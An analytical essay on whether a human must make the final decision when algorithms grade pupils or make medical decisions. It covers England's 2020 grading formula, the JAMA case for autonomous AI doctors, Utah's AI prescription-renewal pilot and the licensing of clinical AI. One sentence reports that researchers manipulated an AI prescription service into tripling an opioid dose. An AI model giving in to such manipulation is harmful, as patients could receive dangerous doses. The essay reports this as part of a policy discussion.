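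A dropout-risk score can be accurate and still be of little use to a teacher. Suppose 40% of the 500 pupils at one school drop out, and 2% of the 500 at another. A program that gives every pupil at the first school the same high score and every pupil at the second the same low one has an AUC of about 79%, counting ties as half. But a teacher at the first school sees 500 identical scores, which don't show which pupils need help.

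Other early-warning systems have done better. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure. It also points out that a simple rule, such as a warning when a pupil's average falls below a set level, can work without machine learning. Wisconsin's experience suggests that schools should first decide how they will help flagged pupils.

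### When a teacher overrides a recommended level

Placement programs recommend a class or level, which a teacher may override. There is much less evidence on how good these overrides are. The closest is the Kenyan experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which pupils got higher scores when teachers could override a program's choice of content. But a teacher can change the next exercise far more easily than a pupil's class.

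Placement overrides are hard to judge even afterwards. Suppose a program recommends basic maths for a girl, but her teacher puts her in the advanced class and she passes, so the override looks right. If the teacher accepts the same recommendation for a boy who would also have passed the advanced class, he does well in basic maths, so the recommendation looks right too and nobody sees the mistake. To find such mistakes, a school could assign pupils near the boundary to a level by lottery and compare how they do, provided it can move any who struggle.

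Teachers may also override a program's recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that designers who build their own social preferences into predictions may get the opposite of what they want, because the people making the final decisions can ignore predictions they disagree with. If a program raised the recommended level for pupils from poor families to make classes more equal, teachers who noticed might stop trusting its recommendations for all pupils.

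### When a formula replaced teachers' grades

Because of Covid-19, the government cancelled England's summer exams in 2020, including A-levels, which largely determine university places. Schools sent in a grade for each pupil in each subject, along with a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical formula to decide the results, and teachers had no power to override them.

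For a large group, the formula ignored the teachers' grades and used only their ranking of the pupils. It took the grades that the school's earlier pupils got in the subject, adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse in previous exams, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. If the adjusted record for a group of 20 was 10% A, 30% B, 40% C and 20% D, the top two pupils got an A and the next six a B. Even if the teacher had given the top five an A, the third, fourth and fifth got a B regardless of their work. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades, and somewhat larger groups got a mixture of the teachers' grades and the formula's.

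When the A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. An excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a university place because of earlier pupils' grades. Fee-paying schools, which more often have very small classes, benefited more from the teachers' generally higher grades. After protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the results four days later, and pupils received the teacher's grade or the formula's, whichever was higher.

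The formula was a merged hybrid that used the teachers' rankings as its human input, though it wasn't AI in the modern sense. Nobody confirmed the individual grades, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds.

The episode is good evidence that people won't accept a system that limits a pupil's grade by her school's history, but it provides little evidence that the teachers' grades were accurate. Teachers would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with about 25% in 2019, and pupils are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Teachers could have produced this rise without being dishonest. If a teacher has ten pupils who each have an even chance of an A or a B, an A is a kind and defensible grade for each of them, but about five would have got a B in an exam.

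The withdrawal also did not show that the formula was less accurate than the teachers. The formula kept national results close to those of earlier years, but that is little evidence of whether each pupil got the right grade. Nobody sat the exams, so neither set of grades could be checked against exam results. A fair comparison would need an ordinary year, in which teachers submit grades and rankings before the exams and the regulator runs the formula without using it to award grades.

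## The argument for a human final decision, premise by premise

When the British government restored teachers' grades in 2020, it had no evidence that they were more accurate than the formula's. Many of the protesters seem to have wanted someone who knew the pupil to judge her, whether or not that made the grade more accurate. A good argument for the final-decision rule therefore needs reasons besides accuracy. At its strongest, it goes like this:

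1. People catch errors that machines make.
2. Someone must answer for the outcome, and only a person can.
3. Choices about treatment or schooling depend on values, which the patient or pupil should settle with another person.
4. Therefore, a qualified person must decide each high-risk case.

Accuracy figures alone can't refute this argument, because the second and third premises could be true even if AI made fewer mistakes than any doctor. But to support the conclusion, the premises have to show why a person must decide every case instead of setting limits for the machine, checking a sample of its work or stepping in when someone objects.

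### The claim that AI alone will be better

The best-known attack on the first premise appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

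Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) give some of the results they rely on.

| Measure | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint, rated favourably (AMIE, 159 simulated consultations) | 97% | 50% |
| Taking the medical history, rated favourably (same consultations) | 85% | 50% |
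| Prescribing appropriate treatment (same consultations) | 90% | 37% |
| Ranking the right diagnosis first (OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases; doctors, 302 of them) | 60% | 15.9% |
| Median time to reach the best insulin dose (randomised trial) | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The essay also cites a Microsoft system that reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did. But those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors and the system would compare in an ordinary clinic.

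These results concern AI working alone. The claim that a doctor would make its results worse needs separate evidence, and Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. Emanuel's group gives two reasons to expect the problem to grow. Experts tend to distrust algorithms, as roughly 75% of studies found, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to correct it. The group also points to chess, where by 2017 engines alone had overtaken even the best human-AI teams. But chess is unusually favourable to machines because the engine has complete information about the position, while a medical AI may lack something the patient knows but nobody has written down.

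The AIs in Emanuel's evidence are far less accurate than the one he gives as an example in an interview, Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), which is right 99.9% of the time and so leaves a doctor almost nothing to correct. On the complex cases, o3's first choice was wrong 40% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, a doctor who kept 95% of its 600 correct answers would change 30 to wrong ones, and would need to correct only 30 of its 400 errors, or 7.5%, to match its accuracy.

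She might not manage even that. The doctors in the comparison ranked the right diagnosis first in only 15.9% of cases. At that rate, they would correctly diagnose about 64 of the 400 cases o3 missed, and in nearly half of those 64 they would have to recognise that they were right and o3 was wrong. They would probably do worse, because the cases o3 missed are likely to be hard for people too. So the forecast is plausible for this kind of case, but no doctor in the comparison worked with o3.

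Emanuel and colleagues also treat old evidence inconsistently. According to epocrates, they dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the 106 experiments on hybrids ended in June 2023, and most of the people in them weren't doctors. Emanuel and colleagues could reasonably reply that better models can only make the AI a stronger partner, and that people did the most harm when the AI was the stronger partner. But doctors' habits may also change as they gain experience with these systems, and the old experiments can't show how. Emanuel and colleagues do make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors.

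Two of the four authors could profit if regulators accepted their argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI and keeps doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. These interests don't make the studies they chose wrong, but they are a good reason to check the selection. The same caution applies to doctors' associations that defend human decisions, because their members have jobs and incomes to protect.

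### Simulated patients and missing outcomes

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts much of the *JAMA* essay. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already assembled the facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. But he doubts that AI can get those facts from patients. He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case directly.

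In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that the laypeople in the study weren't patients. They were passing on someone else's case, so a participant who read about the worst headache of a man's life might type only "bad headache". A man with that headache would be less likely to play it down. This criticism of the study is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Wachter's point that patients often don't know which facts matter. A good AI would have to ask about them. AMIE asked such questions well in simulations, but the patients were actors who had a script to draw on.

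Their best evidence is a study of 461 real visits by Zeltzer and colleagues. In each visit, an AI questioned the patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The doctors' recommendations were worse on average, even though they could have adopted the AI's.

Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study that closely matches this description. The patients used a virtual urgent-care service for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. In 21% of cases the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything. If this is the same study, it supports letting an AI handle the four in five simple cases where it is confident and pass the rest to a doctor. That would still break the final-decision rule, but it is a much smaller change than replacing the doctor.

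Other critics say that AI does worse outside simulations. A critique on the website of the physician Prasad cites a study by Hager and colleagues that used 2,400 real patients' records, in which the models did much worse once they had to gather the information themselves. It also cites AMIE's score of 56% on 100 real patients, with a doctor supervising every conversation. The Hager result is a serious warning, though the models tested are now old. The AMIE score means little unless we know how doctors did on the same patients.

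Sumant Ranji, a physician who studies the quality of care, raises a broader problem in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, using the standard distinction between structures (what a clinic has), processes (what it does) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals have spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure, and found that patients didn't always benefit. Taking a fuller history and naming the right diagnosis are processes too. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where records improved but treatment failures didn't clearly fall.

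The Kenyan trial tested a hybrid, so it is not evidence about AI working alone, but Ranji's general point still holds against the *JAMA* essay. Tod Worner, an internist writing for the conservative outlet Blaze Media (2026), similarly objects that none of the cited studies is a large blinded trial that measured serious clinical outcomes. He is right that even the insulin trial measured how quickly patients reached a dose, not whether they lived longer or had fewer complications. He also demands a placebo, which makes little sense when comparing a doctor with a program.

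The same standard applies to the first premise. No outcome trial has shown that patients do better when a doctor can overrule a highly accurate AI than when nobody can. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment holds back real-world tests of AI alone. The final-decision rule also holds them back, because a hospital that always follows it never finds out what would have happened without the doctor. The first premise is well supported where doctors have information the AI lacks, and where the AI still makes many errors. It is unproven as a claim about every high-risk decision, and it will probably become harder to defend as models improve.

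### A person who answers

In October 2026 Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman published a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that defends the doctor's role on grounds other than accuracy. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases. But someone must then choose which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that the doctor's lasting role is to be responsible for that risk and answer for the decision. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises the commentary and discloses that Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

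They give two reasons why this leads to better decisions. A doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

Both reasons have limits. Having something to lose can make a doctor worse as well as better, for instance if she orders an unnecessary scan because she fears a lawsuit. The second reason fits a family doctor discussing heart drugs much better than a specialist reading images. The radiologist who reads the mammogram may never meet the patient, so she may have no relationship to preserve.

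Parsons and Rodman also say that a doctor really owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in its outcome. This standard is stricter than the final-decision rule as usually worded. Cigna's doctors did not meet it when they signed denials without opening the files.

The claim that only a person can answer for an outcome is partly right. An injured patient may want an explanation, compensation, or assurance that the next patient won't be harmed the same way. An AI can't apologise and mean it, and suspending it doesn't punish it. But the company behind it can pay compensation, and a regulator can take the product off the market. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, had already bought a policy covering its AI when a contributor to KevinMD (2026), a site where doctors publish opinion pieces, objected that an AI can't carry malpractice insurance. Becker's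 Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says the policy holds the system to the same standard as a physician.

So patients can be compensated even if a doctor doesn't decide each case. The better argument for the rule is that patients can get an explanation from someone who weighed their circumstances only if a person did weigh them.

The American Medical Association (AMA) replied to the *JAMA* essay in August. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Many people wouldn't, at least today, but their reluctance could fade, and it isn't evidence of whether a doctor or a language model would treat them better.

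The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published the same week, is more carefully worded. It says doctors remain responsible for balancing risks and making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals. It also gives doctors a part in defining "where human oversight remains essential" and which responsibilities technology can safely support. That wording implies human oversight may not be essential everywhere, so the framework leaves more room for autonomous systems than Whyte's remark does.

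### Whether liability follows control

The second premise would justify moral crumple zones if the law held people responsible for errors they had no chance to prevent. American courts generally decide malpractice cases by whether the doctor gave the care that a competent doctor would have given. If a mammogram program and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient can sue the radiologist, because the radiologist signed the report. To sue the software company instead, the patient would usually have to show that the program was defective, which is hard because even a good program misses some tumours.

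Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, doubts that it is fair to hold a doctor liable for following an AI that turns out to be wrong. As Wachter recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), she asks about a doctor who trusts an AI because it was right the last 20 times, then is sued when it is wrong on the next case. Twenty correct answers are weak evidence that an AI is reliable, because one that is wrong in one case out of 20 still has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. A doctor could therefore easily come to trust it too much without being careless.

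A fairer rule would hold responsible whoever could have prevented the error. If the radiologist had time and the earlier scan in front of her but didn't look, she should answer for the miss. If the hospital had doubled her workload, it should carry much of the responsibility, and so should the company if it knew that its program missed tumours in dense tissue and didn't disclose it. Courts can sometimes reach these results already, since patients may sue hospitals and manufacturers as well as doctors. But the radiologist's name is on the report, while the patient has to find out about the workload or the hidden fault before suing over it.

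European law is moving some responsibility towards companies. A 2024 EU directive on defective products expressly covers software, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In technically complex cases, it allows a court to presume that a product was defective if the injured person would have excessive difficulty proving it. This could help the patient with the missed tumour, although she would still need some evidence that a defect was likely.

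Utah's AI prescription pilot shows how far liability and control could separate. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told the medical board that doctors couldn't opt out of the pilot because the patient decides whether to use it. A doctor could therefore prescribe a blood pressure drug in March and be unable to stop an AI from renewing it in June, even if the patient's kidneys had begun to fail in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a commentary in which Mello says the state's contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. Doctronic's insurance is reassuring, but a patient needs to know whom she can claim against and for which errors.

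### Whose values, and with whom

The third premise is strongest when a correct diagnosis doesn't determine the treatment, as with the patient whose scan showed a lump in the lung. Parsons and Rodman point out that trials and guidelines mostly reflect the people researchers chose to study. A real patient may have three other diseases, live alone, or care more about staying at home than about living longer. They argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine.

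But those values belong to the patient, and a doctor who makes the final decision can ignore them as easily as a machine can. This worry about paternalism was raised about the first centaur care model in 2018. The premise supports a conversation in which the patient decides, but it gives the doctor no special authority over the result. If a well-informed woman would rather have an AI renew her prescription than wait three weeks for an appointment, respect for her values counts against the final-decision rule.

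Another part of the premise is that she should settle the matter with another person. The physician and ethicist John Lantos has reason to doubt this. After treatment for a dangerous condition, he wrote that his doctors followed the evidence, offered him choices and performed procedures skillfully, but that chatbots were better at helping him understand what was going on. He expects AI to become "the brains and the heart" of medicine, while doctors perform procedures such as inserting stents.

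Lantos is a physician, so he knew what to ask and could recognise a bad answer. A frightened patient without medical training may have a very different experience. Wachter thinks patients will still value what doctors bring besides diagnosis and treatment. He compares doctors to doormen, who kept their jobs despite automatic doors because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that, unlike keeping doormen, keeping doctors in charge would cause deaths if doctors make more errors than AI.

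The person who talks to the patient doesn't have to be the one who makes the final decision, although both sides of this exchange assume they are the same person. A doctor could break the news, explain the options and help the patient choose, while software reads the scan and calculates the dose. The third premise would then require a person to discuss treatment with the patient, but it would give no reason to have a person confirm that a bone is broken.

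### Limits that a clinician sets in advance

Even if all three premises are true, a person might be able to catch errors, answer for outcomes and respect patients' values without deciding each case. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, is one attempt at this. It tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

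A doctor might set a target blood sugar for an elderly patient and forbid any insulin dose above 30 units. She chooses a cautious target because the patient lives alone and a fall in blood sugar could be dangerous. Software then adjusts the dose every few days. Nobody confirms each dose, but the doctor has made the choice that depends on the patient's values, and she can answer for it. Waiting for her to approve every change could also do harm, as the insulin trial in the *JAMA* essay suggests.

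The limits don't protect against every error. If the patient eats much less because of a stomach infection, 24 units could be too many even though the doctor allowed 30. The arrangement therefore works best when frequent measurements reveal a mistake quickly and either the software or the patient stops when necessary. It is a poor model for a one-off decision such as whether to remove a breast.

### Eye screening without a doctor's reading

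The FDA went further in 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic takes the photographs, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells her to come back in a year. No doctor reads the images first. In the trial behind the authorisation, the program detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others.

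Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes take the test and 100 of them have the disease it screens for. The program refers 87 of those 100, along with about 90 people without it, so a specialist examines about 177 patients instead of 1,000. A person then decides which of them need treatment. The program wrongly clears the other 13 patients with the disease, and no specialist examines them before their next test.

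Whether this is acceptable depends on what would happen without the program. If a specialist would have examined all 1,000, some of the 13 may lose sight that the specialist could have saved. If most of the 1,000 would have gone untested, the program finds disease that nobody was looking for. The disease also usually develops slowly, so a yearly test gives a second chance to catch it, which would not be true of a fast-moving cancer.

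An emergency physician makes the same argument about access in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026). He sees patients who run out of essential drugs and can't get refills, and says most Americans are choosing between AI and nothing rather than between AI and a trusted doctor. He has joined a company that sells such access, but the problem he describes is real, and requiring a doctor for every case can leave some patients without a decision.

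Accepting that argument too readily is risky, because a government that treats "better than nothing" as good enough has less reason to provide anything better. Rajiva Gupta, the physician who wrote the Hindustan Times piece, warns that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether a state can remove the doctor in stages. In January 2026 it announced an agreement that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The AI asks about the patient's health and reviews the prescription history, but it can't change the treatment. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances and injectables.

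Utah's pilot can't renew opioids, an exclusion that matters because researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose, according to the Los Angeles Times piece. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

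Healthesystems describes three phases in the contract. Only the first follows the rule that a person makes the final decision, because doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it, and from then on they review 5% to 10% each month. Becker's instead describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would make the first phase much longer.

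The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and a majority of its members called for an immediate suspension. The state refused, on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That was a good answer about the first phase, but it didn't address the board's objection to the later phases.

TechTarget reports the results of the first five months. In the table, they are scaled to 1,000 requests.

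| What the AI did | Requests | What the reviewing doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | Agreed in about 655; wanted more information, such as a blood test, in about 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | Agreed in about 193; thought the AI too cautious in about 87 |

*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors' agreement with the AI's recommended renewals rose from 91% to 97% after a second review. At those rates, without review by doctors, between 22 and 65 of every 1,000 requests would lead to a renewal that a doctor would have questioned. Most of those renewals might be harmless. But the doctors judged the cases from information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed the same facts it did. Yesil adds that agreement measures whether the AI follows the protocol and doesn't show that patients avoid harm.

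The phases are also too small to detect rare disasters. If none of the first 250 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 in 1,000. After another 1,000 patients without serious harm, it could still be more than 2 in 1,000. In the third phase, doctors checking a sample would find a common fault but would rarely help the patients it affected. If the AI renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and got 1% wrong, a 5% sample would contain about five of the 100 mistakes, and the doctors would see them after the patients had the drugs.

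As of 12 October 2026, Yesil still says the state plans to reduce oversight if the results are good enough. The pilot is therefore not yet evidence that AI renews prescriptions safely without a doctor, but it is a better way to find out than a ban or an immediate launch. The state could improve it by comparing its patients' hospital admissions and side effects with those of similar patients who renewed through their doctors.

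### Licensing the system

Another proposal is to license clinical AI, roughly as states license doctors. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel argued for this in May 2026, though Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how much doctors will still contribute. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework, according to TechTarget. Axios reported that the FDA, in a discussion paper published in August, considered assessing generative AI devices much as authorities assess doctors.

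A licence could require an AI to pass tests, work under supervision for a time and stay within a defined range of tasks. The regulator could suspend the licence after serious errors. Licensing would satisfy much of the second premise, because a named company would have to answer for the system and could lose the right to sell it.

AI models differ from doctors in two ways that a licence would have to address. A fault in one model can harm patients on the same day in every clinic that uses it, while a bad doctor harms only her own patients. A company can also replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor who passes her exams is still the same doctor a month later. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the original received. A licence should therefore cover a particular version and require new tests after any major change.

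*Beyond the Exam*, from Becker's Hospital Review, argues that no set of exams is enough, because exams test whether a system can perform like a physician, not whether anyone can hold it accountable like one. It proposes "redlines", decisions that must stay with people whatever AI can do. Redlines are more defensible than requiring a human decision in every high-risk case, because drawing them requires identifying which decisions are special. Withdrawing life support is a natural candidate, because the decision depends on the patient's values and nobody can reverse it. Reading a mammogram is a weak candidate, because it depends mostly on recognizing what the image shows.

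### A right to human review

A hospital could also let the AI decide and give every patient the right to ask for a person. This costs far less than having a doctor confirm every case, and it respects patients who are happy with the machine's answer. It is clearly useful alongside other safeguards, but it has a serious weakness as a replacement for them because people ask for a review only when they suspect a mistake.

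A patient can object if the AI refuses her a renewal, but if it grants a dangerous one, she has no reason to complain because she got what she asked for. The 13 people whom the eye program wrongly cleared would also go home relieved. A right to review therefore protects patients much better against unwelcome decisions than against false reassurance, which is often the more dangerous error in medicine.

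Few Americans appeal their insurers' denials, which suggests that people often don't object even when they have reason to. For a review to help, a hospital or insurer would have to tell people that a machine made the decision, make the review free and finish it before the harm is done. The reviewer would also need meaningful control over the decision, or the review would be only a formality.

### The same argument for a teacher's grade

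Suppose the history essay that the program marked at 62 counts towards a university place, and the teacher's 68 would get the pupil in. The first premise seems to apply, because the teacher noticed a good argument that the marking scheme didn't cover. But no later event will show that 68 was right, and the Greek teachers often didn't fully correct a wrong mark even when they could have checked it by counting. Schools have even less evidence than hospitals that a person's final decision improves accuracy.

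The second premise takes a different form in education. American courts have mostly refused to hear claims of "educational malpractice", and the EU's directive on defective products covers injuries and damaged property but not a lost university place. So neither the teacher nor the software company is likely to pay for a wrong mark. The pupil can reasonably ask for an explanation and a correction. The teacher can tell her why the essay earned 68, and she can learn from his answer. But an examiner who reads the essay only after an appeal could also explain the mark, so the need for an explanation supports having a person available, but not necessarily having one mark every essay.

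The two professions differ most on the third premise. Two patients with the same lump in the lung can rightly receive different treatment because they want different things, but pupils who write equally good essays should receive the same mark, whatever they want. If the teacher adds six marks for an argument outside the scheme, he ought to check whether any of the other 29 essays deserves the same credit. A program that applies one standard to everyone has an advantage in marking that it doesn't have in choosing a treatment.

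Values still affect marking, but mostly before anyone reads an essay, when teachers and exam boards decide what the mark scheme should reward. People should make that decision, and pupils and parents should be able to challenge it. Choosing a class is more like choosing a medical treatment. A girl who could take advanced maths, but with a real risk of failing, should be able to discuss with her teacher how much that risk matters to her, because no score can determine that.

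Marking also suits a lighter rule than medicine because its errors are easier to reverse. An exam board can correct a mark weeks later if the university holds the pupil's place open, but a surgeon can't undo an unnecessary operation. A free right to human review therefore works better in marking than in medicine as a substitute for having a person decide every case. It would still correct only the marks that are too low, because a pupil who deserved 62 for an essay and received 68 has no reason to appeal.
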